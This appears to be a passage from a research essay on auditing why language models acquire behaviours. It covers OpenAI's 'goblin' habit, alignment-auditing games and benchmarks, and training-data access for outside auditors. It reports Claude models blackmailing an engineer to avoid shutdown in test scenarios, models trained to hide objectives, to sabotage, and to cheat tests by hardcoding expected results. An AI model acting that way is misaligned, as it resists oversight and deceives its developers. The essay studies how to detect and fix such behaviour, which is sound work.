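OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to suppress the mentions.

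### Which links OpenAI tested

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for its links varies a great deal.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy prompt brings out goblins | Share of mentions, and a fall when OpenAI retired the personality | Tested in use |
| The Nerdy reward favours answers with goblins | Scores of answers to the same task | Measured |
| The reward made goblins more common | Rising mentions during training | Inferred |
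| The habit spread to answers without the prompt | Parallel rises | Inferred |
| Reused answers passed the habit to GPT-5.5 | Word search of the fine-tuning data | Inferred |

The share of mentions alone is weak evidence about the prompt, because people who choose a Nerdy personality may also talk about fantasy games more than others do. Retiring the personality was a better test, since the same people kept using ChatGPT without it. OpenAI's chart of weekly mentions shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the prompt alone caused the difference, mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. Either way, the result is about what triggers the habit in a trained model, not how the model acquired it.

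The comparison of scores is the most useful step in the investigation. It compares answers to the same task, which rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both more mentions of goblins and higher scores. But the reward was supposed to favour playful answers, and playful answers may mention goblins more often. An auditor could test whether the word itself raised the scores, without any training, by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in a few thousand answers and scoring them again.

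Testing the other three links would require some training. The parallel rises could have occurred because the habit spread from the Nerdy answers, or because a second reward favoured creatures whatever the prompt. Repeating a stretch of reinforcement learning without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations. To test the last link, OpenAI could fine-tune one copy of GPT-5.5 on the original examples and another on the same examples with the creatures removed. OpenAI reports neither experiment.

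The missing experiments may not matter much for OpenAI's purposes. Removing a reward and filtering some examples took little effort, and if one of the links is wrong, the company has lost only a few harmless metaphors. An auditor who had to certify that a dangerous habit would not return would need those experiments.

OpenAI's staff used word counts, a comparison of scores, curves over training, and a text search. Their account doesn't mention influence functions, maps of internal activity or crosscoders. But "goblin" is an easy case because a program can count the word. A tendency to give overconfident advice would be harder to count, and the training examples that taught it might share no words with the model's answers.

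Gradient methods could in principle have identified the rewarded answers that taught the habit. In Nautiyal's experiments with the planted word "QZXBT", such methods mostly found the steps at which the model learned anything at all. Nautiyal got a more promising result by calculating the gradient for the planted word alone, instead of the whole answer, and comparing its direction with two targets. One target came from an artificial reply that began with "QZXBT", and the other from the places where the word occurred in the model's real answers. The cosine similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 in the three runs for the target from real answers, and close to zero or negative for the artificial one. An auditor tracing goblins this way should therefore build the query from real answers and look at individual words. The result doesn't yet show that the method would find the responsible answers.

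### Testing a cause by changing the training

Anthropic's staff did more to test their explanations of a more serious behaviour. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, the behaviour might have been a side effect of other training, or the safety training might have had a gap. The safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the scenarios Claude acted on its own with tools, so Claude may have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

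They favour the third explanation. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one of the scenarios when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were attached to the character. Most of the other evidence comes from training models on different data and measuring how often they misbehaved in such scenarios:

- About 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar temptations and resisted them reduced the rate from 22 to 15 per cent.
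- Transcripts of the same kind, in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, reduced it to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much text, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.
- Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked about as well as that larger set, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.
- In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have), together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

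These are real interventions, so they are better evidence than parallel curves, but they show only which data reduces the behaviour. The same stories might have reduced it whatever its cause, just as OpenAI's added instruction can suppress goblins even though it is unrelated to their origin.

Kutasov and colleagues have a further argument against the first two explanations. When they trained several models with reinforcement learning, the models' behaviour kept improving, which should not have happened if that training was the problem. But the runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether other reinforcement learning, such as training on programming tasks, contributed to the blackmail.

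Part of the third explanation also remains untraced. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. This is reasonable, but they did not identify any such stories in the pretraining data or train a model without them. Vetter and colleagues' villain pages are a reason for caution, since they strengthened a villain feature but hardly produced villainous answers. A more direct test would be to pretrain a smaller model without science fiction about AIs, provided that models of that size normally show the behaviour.

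A repaired model can pass tests that resemble its training data and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. If the auditor of the Brannock error fine-tunes the model on "The capital of Veldria is Maren", asking for the capital again proves very little. A better test is to ask where a foreign ambassador to Veldria would present their credentials.

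### Auditing games

Neither investigation shows how often auditors get the right answer, because nobody knows the true cause for certain. Auditing games solve this problem by having one team train a model to have a hidden behaviour, which other people then try to find without being told what it is.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which four human teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, which was related to exploiting errors in the scores it received. Three of the teams found it. Such games are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again, and few other people are qualified.

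Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. An agent with tools for chatting to the model, analysing its training data and examining its internal activity solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. It often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped looking. When another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the tools for examining internal activity were key to winning, as was semantic search, which finds text in the training data by its meaning.

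This is the most direct evidence so far that a tool for exploring training data helps an auditor reach a correct conclusion. It comes from a single hidden objective, and Anthropic tested its agents on the same game it had used to improve them, which may make the results too favourable. The search only retrieved documents and didn't estimate how much any of them influenced the model.

In another experiment, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that an AI auditor detected harmful fine-tuning in 23.1 per cent of cases when it could only read the fine-tuning data, and in 1.4 per cent when it could only question the model. Both rates are for a setting where 1 per cent of harmless cases raised a false alarm. A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for an auditor to learn something by reading a few examples. This would not work for trillions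 of tokens of pretraining text, where the auditor needs a search or ranking to choose what to read.

The largest comparison of tools is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Its main set is 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

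With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they helped in individual cases. The agent discovered that one model was sceptical of AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without one. With each of three other tools, it discovered this in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

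Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why a tool could produce the right evidence without improving the result. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the attempts where the simplest version of the text-continuation tool was available, the agent never called it. Sometimes the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read summaries from an automated testing program questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these attempts they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

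The remaining reason, and the one most relevant to displays of training, is that a display can contain the answer and still fail to help if the person or program looking at it doesn't come up with the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agents read this and went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

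The training method affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, with the milder concealment training. On models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent. A tool that works on one model could therefore be useless on another. None of the tools searched or ranked the training data, so the benchmark doesn't show how OLMoTrace or an influence function would have compared.

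All 56 models in the benchmark have a hidden behaviour, so it can't measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a model without one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in a smaller test. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

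These games mostly test whether an auditor can discover a behaviour, but OpenAI's staff and the auditor of the Brannock error already knew the behaviour and wanted to find its cause. To test how well tools help with that, one team could add the false claim about Brannock to 200 documents in a small model's training data, and also add 200 similar documents that mention Brannock without calling it the capital. Auditors with different tools would then have to name the documents responsible and predict how the model would answer if it had trained without them. Some auditors should have only a keyword search, so that their results can be compared with those of auditors using more elaborate displays.

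### What users think they understand

Studies of how people use these displays have mostly asked for their opinions. A recent example is *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026), which compared seven tools for explaining neural networks. The paper's own tool, also called NeuroViz, shows a small network learning in the browser. Green pulses move forward through the network as it makes a prediction, red pulses carry the error back, and each weight changes when the red pulse reaches it. The user can pause training and see the equation for any unit.

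The participants were 31 graduate students who had already studied neural networks. They spent five to seven minutes with each tool, without set tasks, and then filled in questionnaires. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, NeuroViz scored 81.0 and TensorFlow Playground, an older tool for experimenting with small networks, scored 77.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other five tools scored between 59.8 and 67.2.

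NeuroViz also had the lowest average rating for mental effort, at 1.7 out of 5, and the highest for trust, at 4.2 out of 5. Sharma and Rawassizadeh treat the differences in effort as not significant, but they seem to have corrected for multiple comparisons twice, by multiplying the p-values by six, the number of comparisons, and also dividing the significance threshold by six. With the usual single correction, NeuroViz took significantly less effort than every tool except TensorFlow Playground. Its lead in trust would remain significant only against Netron, which draws a network's structure and doesn't show training.

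Of the 26 participants who gave a clear answer, 19 said that the tools had changed how transparent they thought neural networks were. Nobody asked the participants to predict what a network would do next or to find a fault in one, so the study measured perceived understanding and can't show whether they understood training any better. Participants also rated their own "task accomplishment", giving NeuroViz an average of 4.35 out of 5.

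Trust scores need particular care because trusting a display more helps people if it is accurate but makes them do worse if it isn't. To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers could show people a mixture of accurate and faulty displays and see whether they trust the accurate ones more. The faulty version could be a random walk for a path drawing, or a random selection of documents on the right topic for a list of influential documents.

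The tools in the NeuroViz study also have different purposes. Two of them explain how a language model produces text and were not meant to show how it learns. NeuroViz is a teaching aid that works only with simple networks and small tables of data, such as iris measurements, so an auditor could not use it on a language model.

In some research on training data attribution, a language model has taken the place of human testers. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an attribution method and tests whether the examples it retrieves are more useful for "human inspection" than those of an earlier method, LoGRA. A language model judged the top example from each method for 1,000 queries per model under study. The paper acknowledges that this measures relevance to the query, not causal influence, and that the judge may have preferences of its own. Liu and colleagues used a human expert to rate OLMoTrace's documents,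 but those ratings also measured relevance rather than causal influence.

A document can be highly relevant to a question without being useful to an auditor. For the question about Veldria's capital, a judge would probably rate an encyclopaedia article about Veldria above a news report that merely places a minister in Brannock. If the model learned the error from the news report, the higher-rated document would mislead the auditor. A better experiment would record how often people identify the right source, how long they take, and how confident they are when they are wrong.

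### What outsiders can see

Outsiders could notice the mentions of goblins, as some did, and count them in their own conversations. But identifying the likely cause required reward scores and the text of answers from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had but its users didn't.

How far an outside auditor could get with the Brannock error depends on what the developer releases:

| Question | Fully open model | Weights only | Chat only |
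|---|---|---|---|
| When did the belief appear? | Test the checkpoints | Compare released versions | Compare released versions |
| What produces the answer now? | Disable components | Disable components | No direct test |
| Was the blog in the training data? | Search the data | See whether the model can recite it | See whether the model can recite it |
| Did the blog cause the belief? | Repeat part of the training without it | No direct test | No direct test |

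If the model recited the blog, that would at most suggest it had trained on it, since a model can complete passages it never trained on. Failing to recite the blog wouldn't rule out training on it either, because models can't recite most of their training documents. With the weights, the auditor could also fine-tune the model on the blog and see whether "Brannock" becomes more likely, though this tests only the finished model.

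Users of a fully open model such as Olmo 3 can search the training text without paying for any training. The decisive test requires repeating part of the training, and an auditor may have permission to do this but not the computing power.

Openness also depends on small decisions about record-keeping. Nautiyal controlled every part of the "QZXBT" experiments, yet the training logs stored only hashes of the model's answers. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, which can confirm that two texts are identical but can't be used to read the original. To study individual answers, Nautiyal had to generate new ones from a saved checkpoint. A developer that wants to be able to investigate the next unexpected behaviour should keep the full answers and their scores.

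The public usually gets only a general description of a closed model's training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long and lists the sources in one sentence: public information from the internet up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data Anthropic generated itself. It also states that Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data. This description doesn't name the datasets or give their proportions.

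Even so, the card could help an auditor. If the travel blog first appeared in June 2025, it can't have been in the part of the data that came from the public internet. According to the card, Anthropic's web crawler doesn't visit password-protected pages, follows websites' instructions to crawlers, and identifies itself to site owners. The auditor could therefore ask the blog's owner to check the server's records for a visit. A visit would make it more likely that the blog was in the training data, though the filters might have removed it. Even without a visit, a copy could have come from a third party.

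Anthropic's own staff can look much more closely. The card lists a review of training data as part of the assessment of the model's behaviour. It also lists three interpretability methods that staff tried as practical tools: sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles (models that describe another model's internal activity in words) and attribution graphs. Attribution graphs are easy to confuse with training data attribution, but they show which features inside the finished model contributed to an answer and have no nodes for training documents.

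An outsider can't check such a review without seeing the data. A developer that won't publish its training text could still let an independent auditor submit a limited number of searches, or ask for one stretch of training to be repeated without a chosen group of documents. The auditor would then need assurance that the files and checkpoints are genuine, which the procedures for verifying training records are meant to provide. To investigate the Brannock error, the auditor would need to request only the batches between steps 40,000 and 41,000, the two checkpoints on either side, and enough computing time to run that stretch several times with and without the blog and its copies.
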